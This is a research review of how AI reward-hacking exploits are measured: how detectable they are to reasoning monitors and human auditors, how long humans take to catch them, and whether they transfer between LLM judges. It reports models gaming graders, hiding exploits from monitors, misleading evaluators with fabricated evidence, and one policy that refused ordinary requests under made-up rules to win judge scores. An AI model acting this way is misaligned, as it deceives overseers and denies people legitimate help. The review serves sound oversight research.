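Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, have evidence that an exploit can be hard for a model to find without being hard to detect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with the correct answer leaked in the prompt. In other versions, they made the loophole harder to use by replacing the answer with a calculation of one, two or three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model learned to exploit the direct hint within a few training steps. It took longer when the hint needed more calculation, but every version ended with nearly full reward.

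They then gave the trained models' reasoning to a monitor, a 72-billion-parameter language model. It was good at catching exploits of the complex hints but poor at catching exploits of the direct hint and of another simple loophole, a grader that accepted any negative number as correct. This is probably because a model has to write out a calculation in its reasoning, where the monitor can read it, but can copy an answer or add a minus sign without mentioning it.

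Exploits that take longer to discover in training can therefore be easier to detect, as those produced by the complex hints were. A single sophistication score that added the two measures would hide this difference, and a developer who removed only the loopholes that took longest to find would leave the ones that the monitor misses. The evidence is one experiment with one family of hints, and the explanation applies only to auditors that read the model's reasoning.

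Wang and colleagues also built an auditor that runs the model instead of reading its explanation. It cuts the reasoning off at successive points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the reward each early answer would earn. A model copying a leaked answer can earn the reward almost from the start, while one solving the problem needs most of its reasoning. The suspicion score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used, and the threshold is the policy's average score before training.

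When a 3-billion-parameter model exploited leaked answers, this auditor detected the exploits with an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a reasoning monitor. On programming problems, the auditor scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. Exploits that barely show in the text can therefore be easy to detect with access to the model. However, the method can raise false alarms, because it also gives a high suspicion score to a model that solves an easy problem quickly and then keeps writing.

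### A blind audit by human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested human auditors who had time and specialised tools. They trained a model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. It later exploited the other five as well. Four teams who knew none of this looked for what was wrong with the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of them.

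| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Prompts only | More than 70 | Failed |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. Teams 1 and 2 found them with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into features and show which texts activate each one. Team 3 never used the weights, but prompted the model and searched the data for names and terms that had caught its attention. Access to the training data therefore seems to explain why these teams succeeded and team 4 did not. But the teams also differed in size and background, and team 4 came from outside Anthropic,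 the company that ran the exercise.

The audit may have been easier than a real one, because documents in the data stated the biases outright. A policy that learns an exploit only from its scores leaves no such description. The exercise also didn't include a control model with no hidden objective, so it doesn't show how often teams would report a hidden objective that wasn't there. The model tended to add irrelevant facts, such as the populations of countries, and some teams followed a false lead by searching these for coded messages.

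Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on the public model Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. Two prompting methods that had elicited mentions of the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original elicited almost none from the replica. Since the replica exploits the same kinds of bias, an audit by questioning evidently measures how well the model avoids disclosing the biases when questioned, as well as how well the exploit itself is hidden.

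### Whether detectability describes the exploit or the auditor

In these results, the same exploit is nearly invisible to one auditor and obvious to another, so detectability seems to depend more on the auditor than on the exploit. A detection rate is close to meaningless unless the auditor is named.

The solution is to keep the auditors fixed and vary the exploits. Wang and colleagues did something like this by using the same monitors on policies of several sizes. The monitors were worse at detecting the larger policies' exploits, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better-written reasoning. Since the monitors were the same, the difference had to come from the policies and their outputs. The benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues also supports this approach. Its three best auditors agreed with each other on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as a single model agreed with itself across repeated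 runs (90.1%), so the verdict seems to have depended mostly on the conversation and little on which of the three models read it. The models may share blind spots, though, since human reviewers did not have comparable difficulty with exploits that depend on context.

A useful set of auditors would therefore include different kinds. In the invented example, a reader of the code would nearly always catch the lookup program but might often miss the sorting program, which fails only on ties. An auditor that ran both programs on thousands of random short lists would catch both. If every auditor in the set catches one exploit less often than a second exploit, at the same false-alarm rate, researchers can call the first harder to detect for that set. If the auditors disagree, a table of their separate rates is less misleading than an average.

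Other researchers can use the same set of auditors only if its makers publish the exact models, prompts, thresholds and honest outputs. Models with public weights are safer because companies withdraw old versions of commercial ones. When better auditors appear, researchers can compare them with the old set by running them on the old exploits.

### When the auditor's verdicts feed into training

A fixed auditor is a neutral instrument only while its verdicts stay out of training. If developers withhold the reward from flagged outputs, the auditor becomes part of the training evaluator, and training begins to select for exploits that it misses. The evaluator used to reward a wrong pattern at its false-positive rate, and the combined system now rewards it at about

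$$\text{FPR} \times (1 - D)$$

if the two make their mistakes independently. Suppose a policy writes one exploit in an open version and a quiet version, and the evaluator accepts 80% of each. The auditor flags 90% of the open version and 10% of the quiet one. The open version now earns a reward 8% of the time and the quiet version 72% of the time, so training favours the quiet one even if the policy has no idea that an auditor exists. As the quiet version takes over, the detection rate falls towards 10%. A researcher who saw only that fall might conclude that the policy had become more cunning.

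Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that models trained with a reasoning monitor in the reward learned to obscure their reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect their own early-answer test to become unreliable in the same way if developers penalise high suspicion scores, but they did not try this. Developers who use an auditor only to decide which version of a model to keep also select for exploits the auditor misses, though more slowly. A study of detectability therefore needs at least one auditor whose verdicts the developers do not see until training is over.

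## How much human time it takes to catch the exploit

A person will catch more exploits with an hour to read a program than with one minute, so a detection rate for human auditors should be reported with the time they had. The full measurement is a curve, $C(t)$, which gives the share of exploits that a person of stated skill, with stated tools, has caught after $t$ minutes of work. The curve climbs to nearly 100% within a minute for crude exploits but may still be low after an hour for subtle ones. As with any detection rate, the false-alarm rate should be reported too.

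### Catch times and censored observations

Suppose five reviewers each get ten minutes with the invented sorting program that fails on ties. Three catch the fault, after 2, 4 and 6 minutes, and two are still looking when time runs out. Statisticians call those last two observations censored, because we know only that the catch time is more than ten minutes. Leaving them out gives an average of 4 minutes, and counting them as ten gives 6.4, but both figures are too low. The curve showing the share of reviewers who have caught the fault by each time avoids this error. It reaches 20% at 2 minutes, 40% at 4 and 60% at 6, stays there until 10, and is unknown after that.

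If reviewers stop at different times, the usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator,

$$C(t) = 1 - \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of catches at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number of reviewers still looking just before it. The estimator assumes that the people who stopped early had the same prospects as those who went on. That assumption fails if reviewers stop because the exploit has convinced them, which is presumably a common reason to stop.

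### The 2024 study of misled evaluators

Wen and colleagues ran the early study closest to this measure, in which people judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had 3 minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python had 10 minutes to judge each program, and could write their own tests and run the code. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written each output.

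For each question, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. One policy was trained against a task-specific reward model, fitted to human judgements of such arguments. Another was trained against a general reward model, fitted to user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The false-positive rates below are for the evaluators, measured on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

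| Task and training reward | Time limit | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the outputs from after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the answers of both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from after RLHF (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, and more varied ones. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the individual evaluators, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

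Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have accepted half of the wrong ones. After RLHF, the evaluators accepted about two thirds. Lack of time alone would push evaluators towards guessing, but here the arguments misled them into accepting wrong answers more often than guessing would.

The evaluators' written reasons give some idea of how this happened. Both versions of the model fabricated evidence, but the fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before RLHF and could include plausible statistics afterwards. The model's arguments also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other before RLHF, while after it they stayed consistent and had subtler causal fallacies.

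Incorrect programs the model wrote before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those it wrote after RLHF could pass all three to five. In one pair, the later program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but the earlier program's error was easier to catch because it was in a clearly separated function. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. They also contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

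Wen and colleagues also trained the model on true correctness, using the full test suite or the right answer as the reward, and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. People evaluating the programs became more confident and better calibrated. Those evaluating the answers to questions generally found the explanations unconvincing and were left unsure. So the flaws in the reward seem to matter more than further training itself.

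A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, caught planted flaws but not these programs. Its original builders derived it from a pair of statements in which an assistant says that it is or isn't helpful. Wen and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network and searched for the best settings, but the network also failed to detect the programs. One possible reason is that the planted flaws appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, which may put a model into a distinct internal state. By contrast, a model that learned only to pass simple tests may represent its wrong programs much like its right ones.

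### Faults in the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report problems in the code that make the training less ordinary than it sounded. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question, and it never gave the reward model the passage. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, the policy can improve its score only by making its answers sound right.

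They then reran the training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer base model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they went back to the short passages but kept the newer model, it learned little but still didn't hack the reward, so truncation alone doesn't explain the hacking. Wen and colleagues had told them that limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic design.

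Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. The miss rates therefore measure how hard those particular outputs were to judge, but they are weak evidence that standard RLHF produces such outputs, at least for the questions. The programming result is stronger evidence, although the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have rewarded dense code, which would be a more ordinary explanation for why the later programs were hard to read.

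### From one time limit to a curve

The programming figures can illustrate how a miss rate becomes a time. Assume a constant catch rate $\lambda$, meaning that a reviewer who hasn't yet caught an exploit is equally likely to catch it in any given minute. The share still uncaught after $t$ minutes is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. Evaluators missed 29.6% of the wrong programs after an average of 9.0 minutes before RLHF, and 47.9% after 9.3 minutes afterwards, so

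$$\lambda_{\text{before}} = \frac{-\ln 0.296}{9.0} \approx 0.135 \qquad \lambda_{\text{after}} = \frac{-\ln 0.479}{9.3} \approx 0.079$$

The time needed to catch 90% of wrong programs is $\ln 10 / \lambda$, or about 17 minutes before RLHF and 29 minutes after. By this measure, RLHF made wrong programs take 1.7 times as long to catch. The average review times differ by only 3% because the ten-minute limit keeps both low.

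But the 29-minute figure depends on the assumption as much as on the data. The same measured point also fits a curve in which these reviewers miss 40% of the later programs however long they look, and catch the rest at a rate of 0.218 per minute.

| Minutes of review | Caught, constant rate | Caught, if 40% are beyond these reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 40% |
| 9.3 | 52% | 52% |
| 20 | 79% | 59% |
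| 60 | 99% | 60% |

The first curve reaches 90% at 29 minutes and the second never does. Testing with a single time limit gives only one point, which many curves could fit. Testing a second group of reviewers with 20 minutes each could distinguish these two curves. Recording when each reviewer caught the exploit could also distinguish them, if the time limit was long enough for the curves to separate.

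The published averages are evidence against a constant rate of catching wrong programs. At a constant rate, a ten-minute limit and a 29.6% miss rate would imply an average of under six minutes per wrong program if evaluators stopped checking once they found a fault. They averaged nine minutes over all programs, roughly half of which were wrong. Even if every correct program took the full ten minutes, the wrong ones took about eight. Either evaluators kept checking after they found a fault, or they found most faults late.

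Some exploits may well be beyond a given reviewer, however long they look. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to review model-written code into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example, including the time to write their critique. They still caught substantially fewer of the bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mostly to shorter reviews, but also to gaps in knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries. A reviewer who doesn't know how a library behaves, and doesn't think to check, could spend all day on the code without finding the bug.

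### Solutions written to be checked

Slightly earlier work on human checking time trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, and a much smaller model, the verifier, on school mathematics problems. The prover's prompt assigned it either a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds.

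They then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. When a prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate.

This makes any long catch time harder to interpret, because a policy can become hard to check without exploiting anyone. The obvious control is to time the same reviewers on the policy's correct outputs. If those take longer too, part of the delay comes from poor legibility in general. The result also seems at odds with the comparison by Wen and colleagues, in which rewarding programs for true correctness did little harm to people's judgement. The mathematics solutions, however, became less legible over thousands of training steps,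 and neither reward encouraged readability.

The sneaky solutions are closer to evaluator exploits. Early ones had several blatant errors, while late ones might have a single wrong step in otherwise sound reasoning, and the contractors' accuracy on them fell from round to round. But this result comes from a pilot with 10 people and a one-minute limit. Everyone saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue could have affected the trend. The same pilot found no significant change in human accuracy for a prover trained purely on the verifier's score, which is the condition most like ordinary reward hacking. For the main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues report the average time to a *correct* label, which leaves out people who ran out of time or were fooled. Censoring is meant to account for those cases.

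### Expertise and the ability to run code

In the more recent *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed all the visible checks, much as an exploit passes its test suite. People could take as long as they liked before handing in the code, and they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

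Skill made a clear difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Catch times measured on students may therefore be far from those of senior engineers, and the two groups could also differ in the share of exploits they eventually catch.

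People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they spotted the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have caught the missed defects. Some of the extra time probably went into repairs, and people who missed a defect had mostly stopped because they were satisfied, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 misses. The times for misses are censored observations, and they are harder to interpret because the defect itself affects when the reviewer stops.

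Review time is also not always a good measure of scrutiny. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) is an eye-tracking study of code reviews lasting up to ten minutes. The researchers injected faults into human-written files and labelled some passages as LLM-written. The label was associated with longer reviews but not with closer examination.

Being able to run the code helps only if the reviewer runs it on the right input. One task in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues was to total a customer's charges, and a planted defect made the code ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the defect, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund revealed it at once, because the balance should have been zero. People did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In five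 of those, they looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant. The evaluators in the 2024 study could also run every program they judged, and the exploits that fooled them were the ones that passed their tests.

### What AI assistance changes

An AI reviewer can point a person to the suspicious line, which should reduce the time the person needs to catch an exploit. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industrial study, reports that written explanations from a language model cut the average time to validate a bug warning from about 10 minutes to about 3. Those times cover confirming or dismissing a warning that a tool has already raised, not finding a fault that no tool has flagged.

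False alarms offset some of the time saved. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested language models that review a program, explain their verdict and propose a fix. The models accepted only 0.8% of buggy programs but rejected 16.0% of correct ones. At those rates, in a batch of 100 programs with 10 buggy ones, they would flag about 10 buggy programs and 14 correct ones. Checking these flags would take a person about four hours at 10 minutes each, or about 73 minutes at 3 minutes each. This calculation is only an illustration because it combines two quite different studies. The researchers note that a timed study would have to weigh the time saved against the extra false alarms.

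People can also follow bad advice. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors with an AI critic wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone. But in the debugging experiment in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without AI solved more tasks correctly than those with it, some of whom spent far too long on useless leads. Today's models are much better than those of 2025, so the balance has probably shifted since. Still, assistance can make the slowest catches take longer even while it shortens the typical one. Some participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues asked the agent that had written the code to check it, which adds little if the agent misses the same problem again.

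### The first catch and the later ones

The first reviewer to catch the sorting program has to think of testing a list with ties. After that, anyone can run the program on the list 4, 4, 1 and see the fault in seconds. The time to the first catch and the time to later ones are therefore separate quantities, and averaging them together would misrepresent both.

The gap is largest when somebody has to search through a training log. If a share $p$ of the outputs contain the exploit, each output takes $m$ minutes to read, and the reader recognises the exploit with probability $q$ on meeting it, the expected time to the first catch is

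$$\frac{m}{p\,q}$$

If an exploit appears in 2% of outputs, and a reviewer spends 5 minutes on each output and has a 50% chance of recognising the exploit when it appears, catching it takes 500 minutes on average. Once the reviewer knows the pattern, a simple search may find the remaining instances with almost no extra human time.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool to shorten this first search. It summarises the individual actions of AI agents, maps similar actions close together, and highlights those much more common in one group of runs than in the others. A reviewer then looks at examples from the highlighted regions. The paper measures effort by the number of actions the reviewer must inspect before reaching the first confirmed exploit. On three sets of coding-agent runs, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 actions with the tool, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in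 random order.

One of the three exploits was new. Agents on a coding benchmark called Commit0 copied the original solutions from the project's version history, and after a repair the worst-affected model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Zhong and colleagues report less than ten minutes of human review per discovery, but they did the reviewing themselves and knew their tool well, so someone new to it would probably take longer. The count of actions also assumes that the reviewer recognises an exploit on sight ($q = 1$), which is reasonable for copying from a version history but much less so for the sorting program.

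A description of the exploit can also help automated auditors detect it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading the version history, the model classified this as routine, but it identified the problem when given a report describing the exploit.

Most human studies combine evaluators' first catches with their later ones. Wen and colleagues let nobody judge the same question twice, but ten evaluators shared some 500 programs, so each probably saw about 25 from the trained policy and could have learned its patterns. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, participants fixed 51.4% of hidden defects, up from 27.8%, even though the tasks and defects were new. They checked no more often than before, but they targeted their checks better. Just knowing that such defects exist seems to speed up the search.

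Reviewers may not stay this alert. When a hidden defect came right after a task with an obvious failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if a single good output is enough to make a reviewer less alert, experiments in which half the outputs are wrong will underestimate how long it takes to catch an exploit in a training log where nearly all the outputs are honest.

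## Whether the exploit works on other evaluators

Developers often check a trained policy with a second evaluator. The check is useful only if the second evaluator rejects the exploits that fooled the first, and the transfer rate measures how often it fails to. For a policy trained against evaluator $i$, and an evaluator $j$ that played no part in training, the transfer rate is

$$T_{ij} = P(j \text{ accepts} \mid i \text{ accepts and the output is wrong})$$

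The output has to be wrong because training also improves some outputs, and a second evaluator should accept those. Deciding which outputs are wrong requires an independent standard, such as an answer key or a hidden test suite. If evaluator $j$'s own verdicts were the standard, every output it accepted would count as correct, and the transfer rate would be zero by definition.

### The transfer matrix

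Researchers who have several evaluators can train one policy against each and test each policy's exploits on all the other evaluators. The results form a matrix, as in this invented example with three judges.

| Exploits learned against | Judge A accepts | Judge B accepts | Judge C accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| Judge B | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| Judge C | 20% | 75% | 100% |

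Each row of the table describes one policy's exploits, and each column describes one judge. Judge B accepts most of the exploits learned against the other two, but it may just be lenient. To check, researchers can take wrong outputs from the starting policy that judge A accepts and show them to judge B. If B accepts 65% of those, leniency that B already showed before the policy was trained explains almost all of the 70% in the table.

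The matrix need not be symmetric. Here, exploits learned against A usually work on B, but those learned against B rarely work on A. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), which studies attacks on LLM judges, reports the same kind of asymmetry. Nearly all the judges favoured long answers and italics, while other biases were specific to particular judges.

### Transfer measured with an answer key

Transfer is fairly easy to measure on mathematics problems with known answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward, without reference answers. A different, smaller model, Qwen3-4B, then graded its outputs in three of the runs.

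| Run | Training judge's pass rate | Truly correct | Wrong answers the second judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 61.7% |
| 2 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 63.8% |
| 3 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% | 34.5% → 31.0% |

In the first two runs, the policy became better at convincing both the training judge and a second judge from another model family, but it didn't solve more problems. In the third run, which serves as a control, neither the training judge's pass rate nor the second judge's false-positive rate rose.

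These figures don't give the transfer rate, because they don't show how often both judges accepted the same wrong answer. In the first run, the rate could be anywhere from 49% to 82%. A study needs to record both judges' verdicts on every output to narrow that range.

The second judge's instructions mattered more than the choice of model. On the starting policy's outputs, Qwen3-4B accepted 34.5% of wrong answers when it graded the solutions directly, but only about 0.5% when it first solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. An entry in a transfer matrix should therefore specify the grading procedure as well as the model.

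Exploits learned against stronger judges may also transfer better. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) took exploits learned against three judges from one model family and tested them on Llama-3.2-3B, a judge from another family. Exploits learned against the two stronger judges partly worked on it, scoring 0.07 to 0.36 on the paper's transfer measure. Those learned against the weakest judge hardly worked (0.05 and −0.18). A weak judge probably has more flaws that other judges don't share, so the first exploit a policy finds is less likely to work on them.

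### Exploits that a panel rejects

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers often use stronger judges as the standard. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with one LLM judge marking each answer against a rubric. Three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers but had no influence on training.

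Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by the rubric, that all three panel members rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}\, J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}}$$

For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, $w_{ik}$ is the weight, $N_{ik}$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion, and $J_{ik}$ is 1 if every panel member rejects that credit. If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and every panel member rejects the same four, the rate is 40%.

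| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The starting levels are not evidence of learned exploitation, because a judge that makes random mistakes will keep giving undeserved new credits even if the policy never changes. The rise under the weak judge is better evidence, but part of it could come from a fall in the total number of new credits. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first, and later 39 of 60 are wrong because the policy is running out of real improvements, the rate rises from 39% to 65% with no increase in exploitation.

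Other results in the paper make that an unlikely explanation for the whole rise. Training against the weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits in total as training against the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. However, each set-up had only one training run.

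The exploitation rate counts only exploits that fail to transfer to the panel. If a wrong answer fools even one panel member, the formula excludes it, and if it fools all three, it looks like real improvement. The low rates under the strong judge could therefore mean that the policy exploited that judge less, or that its exploits also worked on the panel.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. When the three panel models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the policy trained against the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical prompts. When they compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the *untrained* policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. The exploit seems to have transferred from one judge to three others as long as they used the same rubric. (The instructions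 for the second comparison did tell the judges to look closely for false claims and padding, which the rubrics mostly left out.)

The panel isn't a perfect standard either. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members agreed with the experts about as well as the strong training judge did. The members' macro F1 scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.3, and the strong judge scored just over 80, so it is hard to know which is right when the strong judge and the panel disagree. The weak judge scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science, so disagreement with the panel is stronger evidence that the weak judge is wrong.

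The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrong credits by the type of error the judge made. In 36.0% of cases the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, in 34.6% it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29.4% it gave credit for matching the topic without the specific claim. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges. At this level of detail, training evidently produced more of the same kinds of exploit. But each category is broad enough to include both obvious and subtle omissions, so exploits could have become subtler without changing the proportions.

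### Larger policies

The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel. This agrees with a result by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who trained policies against learned reward models. According to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, they found that a 6-billion-parameter policy over-optimised about as much as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but noted that other internal findings contradicted this.

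In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference evaluator. The share of criteria that the training judge credited but the reference evaluator rejected fell with policy size.

| Policy size | Medical: over-credited | Medical: reference score | Science: over-credited | Science: reference score |
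|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 57.6% | 16.3% | 48.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 47.1% | 23.2% | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 40.4% | 28.2% | 37.3% | 50.4% |

But the larger policies also met more of the criteria, which left fewer for the training judge to credit wrongly. Dividing the over-credited share by the share the reference evaluator didn't credit gives a false-positive rate, though only a rough one because the reference score weights the criteria. On medical questions, this rate falls more slowly with size, from 69% to 61% to 56%. On science questions, it shows no clear trend, at 74%, 80% and 75%. Most of the apparent improvement on science therefore comes from better answers.

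Neither study can show whether larger policies find exploits that transfer better. Both measure disagreement with a reference evaluator, and disagreement falls either when a policy exploits less or when its exploits start to work on the reference evaluator too. An answer key or a human audit at each policy size would distinguish these two cases.

Yang and colleagues have a good argument that many exploits against the weak judge failed to transfer. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A reference evaluator that was too strict by a constant amount would lower every score equally, so it could not have caused the decline. They acknowledge that the reference evaluator's errors might change as the policy changes, which this argument doesn't rule out.

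### Exploits that also fooled the stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found much stronger transfer. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference evaluator and had it score a large set of answers. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and trained policies against these judges. Some of the judges scored answers immediately, while others reasoned first.

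Policies trained against the judges without reasoning behaved much like the policies above. Their training scores approached the maximum of 9, while their scores from the reference evaluator eventually fell. But when an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, its scores from the reference evaluator kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

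The researchers discovered the exploit by reading 100 outputs, all of which used the same strategy. The policy refused ordinary requests, made up a rule that forbade them, and added text vouching for the refusal. The scores alone would make this look like a success. The reference evaluator still accepted these outputs after the researchers added warnings about the pattern to its instructions.

The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which compared pairs of answers in a public benchmark instead of scoring them one at a time. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6% against a baseline model, higher than several far more capable models. On harder technical prompts, which had a different baseline, it scored 39.1%. Policies that started from two other models scored much lower, so the transfer to GPT-4.1 depended partly on the starting policy.

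A second Llama policy, trained against an 8-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. The benchmark also compares pairs, which may explain why this policy's exploits transferred better, although the policy's training judge was also larger.

The reference evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, was not independent of the reasoning judges, because they had learned from its written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the resulting exploits no longer worked on the reference evaluator. Judges trained on its reasoning had probably copied some of its weaknesses, so a policy that found those weaknesses could exploit both. GPT-4.1 wasn't part of this training, but it also comes from OpenAI and may share some of the same ones.

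A judge's agreement with the reference evaluator on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether exploits would transfer. On a standard measure of agreement, the 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the written reasoning scored 85.9, the version trained on scores alone scored 85.1, and a larger judge without reasoning scored 87.8. Exploits transferred only from the first. Developers who choose a training judge by its agreement with a trusted one can't tell from that figure whether the same exploits will work on both.

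### A search that favours exploits that do not transfer

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that exploits transferred little between reward models. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to attack one reward model. The paper reports some weak transfer for attacks on a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and none between two Nemotron reward models.

The low transfer is partly a result of the method. Once a response scores above a threshold on the target model, the attacking policy earns roughly

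$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is a second reward model's score, and $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. A response that fools both models earns very little, so the search avoids exploits that transfer to the second one. This is a sensible way to find bad responses without a human, because a low second score suggests that the response really is bad. But the result says little about how often exploits transfer when a policy learns them in ordinary training.

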